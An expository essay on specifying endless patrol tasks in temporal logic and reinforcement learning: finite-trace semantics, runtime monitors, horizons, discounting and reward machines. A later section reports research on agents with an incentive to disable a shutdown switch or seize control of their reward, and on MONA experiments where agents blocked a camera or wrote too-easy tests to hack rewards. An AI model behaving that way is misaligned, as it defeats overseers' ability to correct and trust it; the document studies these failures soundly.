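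Yang and colleagues use a related idea in their proof that only finitary formulas are learnable with certain guarantees in every environment. They call a satisfying run "uncommittable" if it ends in a repeating loop and leaving the loop for the same fixed continuation would produce a violation, however many times the loop has repeated. An endless patrol is uncommittable if the robot could park for good after any number of rounds. A violating run can also be uncommittable, as when a parked robot could resume its patrol at any time.

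### Reading the formula over a finite run

Every record of a real robot is finite, and LTL can be redefined to apply to finite runs. Researchers in planning and business process modelling often use this version, called LTLf. It has the same formulas as LTL, but "always" means through the last step, "eventually" means by the last step, and X p is false at the last step because there is no next one. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that GF p and FG p then both mean only that p holds at the last step.

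The proof takes two lines. Let n be the last step.

- GF p requires a p-step at or after every step. For step n, the only candidate is n itself, so p must hold there, and if it does, step n serves as the required p-step for all the earlier steps too.
- FG p requires p to hold from some step through to n. This includes n, and if p holds at n, one can choose n as the starting step.

Suppose a robot alternates between the site and the corridor for a hundred steps, ending in the corridor. It visits the site fifty times but fails GF site under LTLf. A robot that idles for ninety-nine steps and enters the site on the hundredth passes. If an engineer trains a robot in episodes and checks the patrol formula this way at the end of each one, the result depends only on where the robot is at the last step.

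With two separate sites, the task becomes impossible. GF a ∧ GF b would require the robot to be at both on the last step. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a similar example:

$$\text{F}\,a \wedge \text{G}(a \to \text{F}\,b) \wedge \text{G}(b \to \text{F}\,a) \wedge \text{G}(\neg a \vee \neg b)$$

A robot must visit site a at least once, follow every visit to a with one to site b and every visit to b with one to a, and never be at both sites at once. An endless run can satisfy these requirements by alternating between the sites. In a finite run, the robot's last visit, whether to a or b, is not followed by the required visit to the other site.

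LTLf works well for tasks that are meant to end. For example, G(a → F b) still usefully means that b follows every a before the run ends. Problems arise when people move formulas between LTLf and LTL without checking them. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali describe a shortcut that researchers had wrongly assumed to be valid in general. It extends a finite run with an "end" event that repeats for ever, makes all other labels false from then on, and applies ordinary LTL. They used a model checker, a program that tests formulas against all possible runs, to check the shortcut on the standard patterns of Declare, a process-modelling language. The shortcut preserved the meaning of every pattern but one.

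Extending a finite run with an end event does not preserve the truth value of GF site. If the run finishes at the site, the formula is true under LTLf but false under ordinary LTL, because the extended run has no visits after the end event. Extending the run by repeating its last state forever gives the same answer as LTLf here, so LTLf in effect treats the robot as if it stayed wherever it was when the record stopped.

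### Watching a live patrol

The same difficulty affects runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor watches a system as it runs and checks it against a formula. Bauer and colleagues argue that two verdicts are too few and propose three: true after a good prefix, false after a bad prefix and inconclusive otherwise. With only two verdicts, a monitor that used LTLf for GF site would change its verdict every time the robot entered or left the site.

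Their method builds the monitor automatically from the formula, using one automaton for the runs that satisfy the formula and another for those that violate it. As the system runs, the monitor tracks whether each automaton could still accept some continuation. The verdict is true if only the first could, false if only the second could, and inconclusive if both could. For GF p, both possibilities always remain, so after simplification the monitor has a single state and its verdict is inconclusive at every step.

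Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no further observation can lead to a verdict of true or false. For GF p, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one, so the monitor can never reach a verdict, whatever the robot does. They tried their method on 97 LTL formulas from a survey of specifications, and 43 of them produced a monitor of this kind. (The paper gives the number as 44 elsewhere.) *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites the share, 44%, as a reason to replace the three-verdict approach with a semantics under which monitors can provide more information about such formulas.

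Waiting for the robot to repeat itself does not solve the monitor's problem. If a system with finitely many states returns to the same state, it can repeat the same loop forever, and some verification methods rely on this. But Bauer and colleagues note that a monitor usually has access to only a few variables, not the full state. On the fast route of the two-route patrol, the robot's location repeats every two steps while its hidden wear keeps increasing.

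In the base-and-job mission, the monitor returns false if the robot breaks the ordering rule by visiting the base twice with no job in between. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, and this mission qualifies because the robot could break the ordering rule at any time. Even so, the monitor does not catch every failure. If the robot parks in the corridor for good, it violates the mission, but the verdict stays inconclusive for ever, as it would for a robot that did the job perfectly. To get an alarm when a robot parks, an engineer has to change the task, for instance by setting a deadline for the next visit.

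## What a finite-horizon reward selects instead

In the first 100 steps of the two-route patrol, the robot visits the site 50 times on the fast route and 25 times on the slow one. An optimiser maximising a plain sum of rewards with H = 100 therefore correctly selects the fast route, even though the robot breaks down on that route after step 100 and never visits the site again.

A longer horizon changes the result. The fast route's total stays at 50, while the slow route's total keeps growing.

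| H | Fast route | Slow route | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | fast |
| 199 | 50 | 49 | fast |
| 200 to 203 | 50 | 50 | tie |
| 204 | 50 | 51 | slow |
| 1,000 | 50 | 250 | slow |

From H = 204 on, the reward selects the endless patrol, but that threshold depends on how long the robot's motor lasts. If the motor lasts an even number of steps L on the fast route, that route earns L/2 in total, and the slow route overtakes it only at H = 2L + 4. For a motor that lasts a million steps, H would have to be at least 2,000,004. For any H an engineer fixes in advance, a fast route that lasts long enough will earn more reward than the slow one.

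Tests of fixed length have the same weakness. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) follows standard practice in scoring agents on endless tasks by how many cycles they complete in 1,000 steps. On this measure, the slow route scores 250 and the original fast route scores 50, but a fast route that lasted 600 steps would score 300 and rank above the slow route.

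In reinforcement learning, the engineer usually has to choose the reward without knowing the transition probabilities. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) build this constraint into their definition of an optimality-preserving translation. The translation may use the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its probabilities. Every policy optimal for the new objective must also be optimal for the old one, whatever the probabilities are.

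A small change to the two-route patrol shows that counting visits over H steps fails this test. Suppose the robot no longer has a fixed lifetime on the fast route, but breaks down for good with probability p at each step. It will then break down eventually with probability 1, so the satisfaction probability of GF site is 0 on the fast route and 1 on the slow one. For an even H, the expected number of visits on the fast route is

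$$\sum_{k=1}^{H/2} (1-p)^{2k}$$

With p = 0.01 and H = 100, this is about 31 for the fast route, compared with 25 for the slow route. Raising H to 1,000 puts the slow route ahead, 250 to about 49. But if p is 0.001 at H = 1,000, the fast route is ahead again, with about 316. For any H of at least 2, the fast route has the higher value when p is small enough, although the states, actions and labels stay the same.

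No reward that depends only on the labels of the first H steps solves the problem. Take two routes, A and B, and two environments. In the first environment, A leads to an endless patrol and B lapses after step H. In the second, these outcomes are swapped. Each route has the same first H labels in both environments, so it gets the same score in both. If A scores at least as high as B, A is an optimal choice in the second environment, where it lapses. Otherwise, B is the optimal choice in the first environment, where it lapses.

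An engineer who knows that the fast route wears out the motor can withhold the reward for visits on that route. Even a horizon of H = 4 then produces the right choice, but only because the engineer has already worked out which route lasts.

### Parking after the last reward

A longer horizon does not help if the reward runs out. Suppose a robot should keep visiting sites a and b, but an engineer gives it a reward of 1 for its first visit to each site and nothing for later visits. This rewards F a ∧ F b instead of GF a ∧ GF b. Once the robot has visited both sites, its score is 2 whether it keeps patrolling or parks. If the engineer also subtracts 0.01 per move for energy use, the optimal policy is to visit each site once by the shortest route and then park for good.

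Rewarding every visit postpones this behaviour until the end of the horizon. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a small grid with a limit of three steps. The agents received a reward of 50 for reaching one goal and 20 for reaching the other, with a penalty of 1 for each move and none for staying put. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to go to the closest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it was. A patrol robot penalised for each move would likewise stop moving once it could no longer reach a site before step H.

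The end of the horizon can also make reckless actions worthwhile. In a problem that Pardo and colleagues call "Last Moment", the agent can wait and receive nothing, or jump into a trap for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 at every later step. If the episode lasts T steps, the best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and then jump. They found similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, when it had 300 steps in which to move forward. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

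The objective causes this failure, and training in short episodes doesn't have to. In other experiments, Pardo and colleagues reset the simulation at a time limit but had the learning program add an estimate of the rewards still to come from the last state. With this method, called partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of its reinforcement learning software, likewise explains that when a time limit interrupts an endless environment, the last state is not terminal.

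A finite-horizon objective is appropriate for tasks that end at step H. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), for example, states its tasks in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs, because its episodes end at a fixed horizon.

### Horizons long enough to contain a loop

There is a good argument that a very large H is enough in a known deterministic system with finitely many states. Let a combined state consist of the environment's state and the progress on the task, such as whether the robot has done a job since its last report. Let N be the number of combined states. Some of these are accepting states, chosen so that a run satisfies the task exactly when it visits accepting states infinitely often. For GF site, the accepting states are those labeled "site".

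Suppose a run visits accepting states more than N times. There are only N states, so by the pigeonhole principle it must visit some accepting state at least twice. The robot can then repeat the actions it took between those two visits. Nothing is random, and the combined state includes everything that affects what happens next, so these actions always lead back to the same state. The robot can repeat this loop forever, so a finite run is enough to prove that an endless patrol is possible.

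The argument also provides a horizon. If the robot can do the task at all, it can reach an accepting state that lies on a loop within N steps, and then go round a loop through that state in at most N steps. It can therefore make N + 1 accepting visits within

$$N + N \cdot N = N^2 + N$$

steps. With this H, the highest possible number of accepting visits exceeds N exactly when the task is possible.

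The original two-route patrol has 106 states, and GF site needs no extra record of progress, so the formula gives H = 11,342. In that many steps, the robot makes 2,835 visits on the slow route but only 50 on the fast route, where it never passes through the same accepting state twice because the state records the wear. The bound covers the worst case, and H = 204 would have been enough here.

The engineer still has to find the loop in the run and tell the robot to repeat it. A policy that is optimal for H steps may follow the loop for most of the run and then leave it for one last reward, as in the Last Moment problem. The loop must also exist in the combined system, because a loop in the task description alone may be physically impossible. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) gives an example of such a loop, which would require an agent to be in a yellow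 region and a green region at the same time.

Program verification uses the same idea in bounded model checking, which searches for violations of a formula among runs of limited length. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* (Biere, Heljanko and colleagues, 2006) explains that a finite path can represent an endless run if it returns to an earlier state. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) points out that a path without such a return gives no information about what happens after its last state.

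A search length k is a completeness threshold if checking all prefixes up to length k settles the formula for the whole system. According to *Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (2012), LTL model checking always has such a threshold. Its size depends on both the system and the formula. For F p, *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) gives the threshold as the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state.

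These lengths can be enormous. Biere and colleagues note that even a simple binary counter needs exponentially many steps in the number of bits before it loops. A 30-bit counter goes through more than a billion values before it returns to the first, and a robot whose state includes a detailed record of wear or elapsed time could take as long to return to an earlier state.

### Unknown and random systems

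The pigeonhole bound is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know N. If the engineer leaves the motor's wear out of the model, the fast route seems to return to the same state every two steps, and the argument leads to the false conclusion that the robot can patrol forever.

With randomness, the argument fails even if N is known, because completing a loop once no longer guarantees that the robot can complete it again. In the version of the two-route patrol with a constant risk of breakdown, the fast route uses only two of the system's eight states. With p = 0.01, a robot on the fast route makes more than eight visits with probability 0.99^18, or about 83%. By then it has passed through the same accepting state many times, but it is still certain to break down eventually.

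Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, provide a counterpart for random systems. Under a fixed policy that uses only the current state, a run eventually enters a closed group of states, which it can never leave and within which every state can be reached from every other. The ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in one such group twice. If S is the set of states and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability, then

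$$T \leq 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\left(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\right)}$$

For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this upper bound is about 740 billion steps. Most systems with these numbers settle far sooner, but an engineer cannot rely on that without knowing more about the system. On the fast route with constant risk, the only closed group is the "broken" state, which the robot reaches after 1/p steps on average. With p = 0.001, about 90% of 100-step trials would end without a breakdown.

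Yang and colleagues point out that learning algorithms can give guarantees for infinite-horizon tasks if they are given either the time the system takes to settle or its smallest transition probability. They add that the settling time is generally unknown.

### A good policy from an inexact score

Any finite prefix can continue in a way that satisfies GF site or in a way that violates it, so no finite-horizon score can equal the formula's truth value. A policy that maximises such a score may still patrol perfectly in a particular system, as it does in the original two-route patrol with H = 204. Planners that look only a few steps ahead can also satisfy LTL formulas if they track progress in another way. For finitary formulas the score can be exact, and Yang and colleagues use this to turn learning such formulas into a finite-horizon reward problem.

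Requiring an objective to rank all policies correctly is stricter than requiring it only to pick the right optimal policy. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings they can produce. They chose this stricter standard partly because training an agent to find an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible in practice. They argue that an objective that ranks the other policies correctly is then more likely to guide training well.

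Suppose the patrol has a third route, on which the robot visits the site every tenth step without end. At H = 204, the original slow route still scores highest with 51 visits, followed by the fast route with 50 and the new route with only 20. If training doesn't find the slow route, the reward will favour the fast route over the new one, even though the fast route ends in a breakdown.

### The safety case for short horizons

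Some AI safety researchers want agents to have short horizons because such agents gain nothing from what happens later. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024) warns about agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans. If people tell such an agent to maximise its reward but may withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over the reward. The paper proposes barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because tests are unlikely to uncover this tendency. A 2024 summary of the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) adds that testing whether a system would bypass human control may give it the opportunity to do so.

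A patrol robot can have the same incentive. If someone switches it off for good, its run violates GF site. If people might do this and the robot can disable the switch without hindering its patrols, a policy that disables the switch and patrols is more likely to satisfy the formula than one that leaves the switch working. A run that ends in shutdown would satisfy F off ∨ GF site, but the robot could then satisfy that formula by switching itself off. With a finite-horizon reward and H = 100, a shutdown at step 101 doesn't reduce the robot's reward, though a shutdown at step 50 still does.

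Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reduce the horizon to a single step. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. It targets hacks that take several steps to set up. In state s, training favours the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future. Rewards from later steps do not count. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. A patrol robot trained this way would leave for the next site because the overseer approves of leaving.

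In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent on a grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view could push in two blocks and earn twice the reward. The agent with a one-step horizon did not learn this trick, but agents with longer horizons did. However, when the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

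They also trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passes them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, higher-quality tests.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version with a horizon of M steps. This objective excludes rewards beyond the cut-off, whereas discounting only reduces their weight. The excluded rewards can still have an indirect effect because they influence the agent's later actions.

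An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, and MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented it as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

### Renewing a finite task from outside

A designer could combine short horizons with an endless patrol by giving the robot one finite round at a time and having a person or a scheduling program start the next. This would also limit how much the robot does between decisions by someone else. *Position* (2025) argues that regulation of AI agents should be based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

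Renewal alone does not solve the problem in the two-route patrol. If the first round lasts 100 steps and rewards visits, the robot takes the fast route and is broken when the next round is due. Each round must also leave the robot fit for the next. Suppose every round starts with the robot at its charger, its battery full and its motor in good order, and the robot can always visit all the sites and return to this condition within H steps. Then the rounds can repeat forever, even though the success of each is determined by its first H steps.

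The condition at the end of a round has to cover everything that affects later rounds. If it covers only the robot's location, a robot on the fast route can pass every check until its motor fails. Someone therefore has to inspect the motor between rounds, or the robot has to measure the wear itself.

Random failures also make maintenance necessary. If each round succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the robot has about a 37% chance of completing 100 rounds in a row, and it eventually fails with probability 1. If someone repairs the robot after every failure, it completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1. This satisfies GF site, which allows interruptions as long as the visits always resume.

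With renewal, people can stop the patrol by not starting another round, and the robot doesn't need an endless objective of its own. But the patrol continues only if the scheduler keeps working, so a guarantee of GF site has to cover the robot, the scheduler and whoever does the repairs.

Short rounds also provide this safety benefit only if the training objective ends when the round does. If the learning program gives the robot credit in one round for rewards in later rounds, the robot's horizon extends beyond the round, and the robot again has a reason to make sure the later rounds take place. Partial-episode bootstrapping gives this kind of credit when it adds the estimated value of what comes after a time limit.

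## Discounted and average rewards over an endless run

A discounted reward counts every step of an endless run, but the steps after step $n$ carry only a fraction $\gamma^n$ of the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, and with $\gamma = 0.999$, the first 4,603 steps do.

In the two-route patrol, the discounted totals are

$$\text{fast: } \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots + \gamma^{100} = \frac{\gamma^2(1-\gamma^{100})}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{slow: } \gamma^4 + \gamma^8 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^4}$$

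With γ = 0.99, the fast route scores about 31.2 and the slow route about 24.4, so the optimal policy takes the fast route, which ends in a breakdown. With γ = 0.999, the slow route scores about 249.4 and the fast route about 47.5. The totals are equal when $\gamma^{100}(1+\gamma^2) = 1$, near γ = 0.9932.

Like the required horizon, this threshold depends on how long the motor lasts. If it lasts L steps, L replaces 100 in the equation and the threshold becomes roughly 1 − 0.69/L. At γ = 0.999, with a motor that lasts 700 steps, the fast route again has the higher discounted total, about 251.4 to 249.4.

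The version with a constant breakdown risk of p per step gives an even simpler rule. The fast route's expected discounted total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \big(\gamma(1-p)\big)^{2k}$$

and this is larger than the slow route's total exactly when p < 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, any risk below 1% per step makes the fast route optimal, although a robot on that route is certain to break down eventually. Discounting by γ has the same effect on an expected total as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole run ends. A breakdown risk smaller than that is not enough to outweigh the fast route's more frequent visits.

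An engineer therefore has to know something about p before choosing γ. Kazemi and colleagues likewise say that in continuing tasks generally, the discount factor has to be close enough to 1, but how close depends on transition probabilities the learner does not know.

If γ is set extremely close to 1 to be safe, learning algorithms converge slowly and can become unstable, according to Kazemi and colleagues. The differences in value between the best action and the others can also become too small for a neural network to resolve. They add that a network often cannot represent a policy that is best from every state, so training has to compromise between states, and discounting makes the result depend on where the runs start.

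### Why every discounted reward fails somewhere

So far the rewards have been simple counts of visits, and a cleverer reward might do better. A reward machine is a finite automaton that updates its internal state at each step and gives a reward that depends on that state. For example, an engineer can use one to reward a report only if the robot has done a job since its last report.

Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine is enough, even for reaching a goal. Their environment has four states: a start, a goal, a waiting state and a dead end. The agent has two options at the start.

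- The direct action leads to the goal with probability $p_1$ and to the dead end otherwise.
- The other action leads to the waiting state. At each step there, the agent stays with probability $p_3$ and moves on to the goal otherwise.

An agent that reaches the goal stays there forever. The proof takes an arbitrary reward machine and γ, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and then sets the probabilities so that this pair fails.

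1. Suppose that $p_1$ and $p_3$ are both 1. The direct action always reaches the goal, and the other action leads to an endless wait. If the translation is correct, the direct run must have a higher discounted total than the endless wait. Let ε be the difference.
2. Choose a step t late enough that all the rewards after it add up to at most ε/2. This is possible for any γ below 1, because those rewards total at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$.
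3. Now lower $p_3$ very slightly. An agent that waits is then certain to reach the goal eventually, but it will very probably still be waiting at step t. Its expected total can therefore exceed that of an endless wait by only a little more than ε/2.
4. Lower $p_1$ very slightly as well. The direct action's expected total hardly changes, so it is still the higher of the two. But the direct action now reaches the goal with probability $p_1$, which is less than 1, while waiting reaches it with probability 1.

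The reward machine therefore leads to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, with γ = 0.99, $p_1$ = 0.9 and a chance of 0.001 per step of leaving the waiting state. The direct action scores about 89.1 and waiting scores about 8.9. Raising γ to 0.9999 puts waiting narrowly ahead, but the direct action is well ahead again if the chance of leaving also falls to 0.0001.

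The proof does not depend on the reward machine having finitely many states. Alur and colleagues point out that it therefore covers rewards that depend on the entire history, and that a small modification covers safety tasks. The proof also covers patrols, because the agent in this environment cannot leave the goal once it gets there, and so satisfies GF b exactly when it satisfies F b, where b is the label of the goal.

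The order of the choices matters because the engineer picks the rewards and γ before the probabilities are set. Learning schemes with adjustable discounts leave a parameter to be chosen, such as r in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses a discount factor of 1 − r at accepting locations and 1 − r² elsewhere.

### Average rewards and rare visits

A limit-average reward does not depend on any finite number of early steps. In the two-route patrol, the fast route has an average of 0 and the slow route an average of 1/4. These averages are the same whether the motor lasts a million steps or fails at random with a tiny probability p.

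Average reward can also specify the task of reaching a goal. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine with two states, which gives 0 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. A run's average is then 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, so the expected average equals the probability of success. For a safety task, the agent instead earns 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

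A patrol is harder to specify with an average reward, because the average reward for visits measures how frequent they are, whereas GF site requires only that they never stop.

| | Reliable route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The robot visits the site once every 1,000 steps, without fail | With probability 0.9 the robot is at the site at every step; with probability 0.1 it breaks down at once |
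| Limit-average reward for visits | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Satisfaction probability of GF site | 1 | 0.9 |

The risky route's average reward is 900 times that of the other route. An owner who wants as many visits as possible might prefer the risky route, but it is the wrong choice for GF site. Raising the discount factor does not help either, because the risky route has far more visits both early and late.

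A single run with a positive limit average must contain infinitely many visits. The converse is false, because a robot that visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF site but has a limit average of 0.

A reward machine can correct the comparison in the table. Suppose it counts the steps since the last visit and gives a reward of 1 whenever there has been a visit in the last 1,000 steps. The reliable route then has an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for the risky route. But if the robot on the reliable route returns only every 2,000 steps, its average falls to 0.5 and the risky route again has the higher average.

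Alur and colleagues proved that every repair of this kind fails in some environment. They consider abstract reward machines, which receive state labels but not the states or actions themselves. The proof for the formula GF b goes as follows.

1. Feed the machine labels without b for ever. It has finitely many internal states, so it eventually goes round a cycle, which has some average reward. Feeding it b at every step also leads to a cycle. Every cycle of the b kind must have a higher average than every cycle without b, because otherwise the machine would sometimes prefer a run that never satisfies b to one that always does. There are finitely many cycles, so the smallest difference between the two kinds is some positive number ε.
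2. Take a part of the machine that it cannot leave once it has entered. This part contains a cycle without b. From a state on that cycle, a single b followed by suitable further labels brings the machine back to the same state.
3. Now build a run that goes round the cycle without b m times, makes the detour with b once, and repeats this for ever. It satisfies GF b. If the cycle has k steps and the detour has k′, the average reward of the run is above that of the cycle by at most
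$$\frac{k'}{mk+k'}$$
which is below ε/2 for a large enough m.
4. Offer the agent a choice between this run and a gamble that leads to b at every step with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. For p close enough to 1, the gamble has the higher average reward, but it satisfies GF b only with probability p.

For a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every b, the cycle and the detour each have one step. Setting m = 999 and p = 0.9 produces the reliable and risky routes in the table.

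This theorem is narrower than the one about discounting. It rules out a single abstract machine that works for GF b in every environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether an engineer could build a different machine for each set of states, actions and labels without knowing the transition probabilities.

### A reward machine that receives states and actions

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average rewards. The result also covers every other omega-regular objective, meaning one that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can describe. Their reward machines receive the state, the action and the next state at every step.

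The result requires memory. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its one visit, the car stays on the road forever, so its limit average is the reward for staying on the road, the same as for a car that never visits the station. A reward that depends only on the current transition therefore cannot distinguish the two cars, even if the engineer knows all the probabilities.

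They also prove that rewards without memory can fail for recurring tasks. In their example, the agent can gamble on reaching a state where it satisfies the objective at every step, or choose an action that usually changes nothing but occasionally leads to a visit. Repeating the second action produces infinitely many visits with probability 1, but the gamble has the higher average reward, as in the comparison of reliable and risky routes.

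Their construction does not reward visits as such. It is easiest to follow when the engineer knows which transitions are possible, though not how probable they are. The machine works with combined states of environment and task progress. It looks for what may be called a closed patrol: a set of combined states with one chosen action in each, such that

- a robot that follows the chosen actions never leaves the set,
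- it can get from every state in the set to every other, and
- the set contains a visit to the site.

A robot that follows a closed patrol visits the site infinitely often with probability 1. Le and colleagues call closed patrols accepting simple end components and define them for general omega-regular objectives. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step of a closed patrol, whether or not the robot is at the site. If the robot deviates from the chosen action, the machine gives 0 from then on.

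The penalty for deviating prevents the robot from earning rewards without patrolling. Suppose a robot in the corridor can either wait there or go to the site, and always returns to the corridor afterwards. Both places belong to the patrol, so if the robot earned 1 simply for being in one of them, it could wait in the corridor for ever and collect the full reward. The machine therefore has going to the site as its chosen action and stops the rewards if the robot waits.

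On the reliable route, the robot now earns 1 per step during the 999 steps between visits as well, so its average is 1. The risky route has an average of 0.9. In general, each run has an average of either 0 or 1, and two facts link the averages to the satisfaction probabilities:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \leq \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ there is a policy } \pi' \text{ with } \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi) \leq J_{\text{avg}}(\pi')$$

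The inequality in the first line holds because a run can have an average of 1 only if it eventually stays in a closed patrol. For the second, let π′ follow π until the robot enters a closed patrol and then take the chosen actions. Almost every run of π that satisfies the formula enters a closed patrol, so π′ does at least as well. The highest average therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and any policy that maximizes the average also maximizes the satisfaction probability. A learner may never find an exact optimum, but a policy whose average is within ε of the best also has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best.

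If the engineer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record the ones that have occurred. It works out the closed patrols from this record and revises them whenever a new transition appears. It then also cancels the penalty for earlier deviations, since they may have been reasonable given the new evidence. A set of states may wrongly seem closed for a while because a rare slip out of it has not happened yet. But if the robot keeps taking the same actions, a slip with positive probability eventually happens with probability 1, and the machine then adds it to the record.

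The drawback is that the machine's size grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions. An environment with ten states and two actions has 200 conceivable transitions and so 2^200 possible records, and the machine must also track progress on the task. When the possible transitions are known in advance, the machine can be as small as the automaton for the formula.

### Why the two theorems are consistent

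Le and colleagues note that their result does not contradict the impossibility theorem for GF b, because the abstract machines in that theorem receive only labels. The impossibility proof also fixes the machine before choosing the environment, which can then contain a stretch without b that is too long for the machine's memory. Le and colleagues instead start with the states, actions and labels, and build a machine large enough for them.

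A timer would still not be enough, because in a random environment the wait for the next visit can have no upper limit, even with only a few states. Le and colleagues' machine avoids this problem by rewarding the robot for following a plan that is certain to return it to the site, however long that takes.

No such construction can make discounting work, because the impossibility proof for discounted rewards already allows rewards that depend on all the states and actions so far. The proof changes only the probabilities.

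### Learning an optimal policy in the limit

A correct reward is useful to a learner only if some algorithm can find a policy that maximises it. Kazemi and colleagues explain that convergence results for average-reward learning usually require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Reward machines tend to violate this condition. For example, a machine that counts visits to the petrol station cannot go back from "once" to "never".

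Le and colleagues prove convergence without this condition by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, their algorithm calls a standard discounted learner with

$$\gamma_k = 1 - \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{error at most } \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{probability of failure at most } \frac{1}{k^2}$$

Successive rounds therefore put more weight on distant steps and become more accurate. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Only finitely many policies choose a fixed action in each combined state, so there is a positive gap between the best average reward and the next best. Once γ is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, any policy that the discounted learner accepts must have the best average. From some round on, every policy that the algorithm produces is therefore optimal. Together with the translation, this proves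 that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL formula in the limit.

In the two-route patrol, with a reward for each visit, γ passes the threshold of 0.9932 in round 147. The slow route then leads by about 0.14, much more than the permitted error of 1/147, so every successful round from then on selects it. If the motor lasted a million steps, the switch to the slow route would come after about 1.44 million rounds.

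The algorithm gives no signal when it has reached the last wrong policy. An observer who does not know the motor's lifetime cannot tell from the first 10,000 rounds whether the preference for the fast route is final. Le and colleagues therefore offer no bound on the time needed. The theory of sample bounds explains why none is possible without knowing more about the environment.

### Ranking every policy

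The reward machine of Le and colleagues identifies the best policies but can rank the others badly. For example, a robot that waits in the corridor for one step before each trip to the site satisfies GF site with probability 1. But waiting is not the chosen action, so the robot's average reward is 0, the same as if it had never patrolled.

Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms for stating objectives by the full rankings of policies they can produce, with ties allowed. They say one formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms. LTL, limit-average rewards and discounted reward machines are incomparable, because each can produce a ranking that the other two cannot.

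One argument against discounted rewards uses two states, home and away. At home, the agent can stay or leave, but once it leaves it can never return. Let α be the policy's probability of leaving at each step. If α = 0, the agent stays home forever, and if α > 0, it eventually leaves with probability 1. The formula G home is therefore satisfied with probability 1 when α = 0 and probability 0 when α > 0. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at home, its limit-average reward has the same values.

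A discounted reward cannot jump in this way. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for each step at home, the results are:

| α | Discounted total | Limit average | Probability of G home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 98.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 49.3 | 0 | 0 |

When α is tiny, the agent is very likely to stay home during all the steps that carry significant weight, so its total is close to that of an agent that never leaves. Subramani and colleagues prove that, for every discounted reward machine in this environment, the total approaches that of the α = 0 policy as α approaches 0. So if all the policies with positive α tie, the policy with α = 0 must tie with them.

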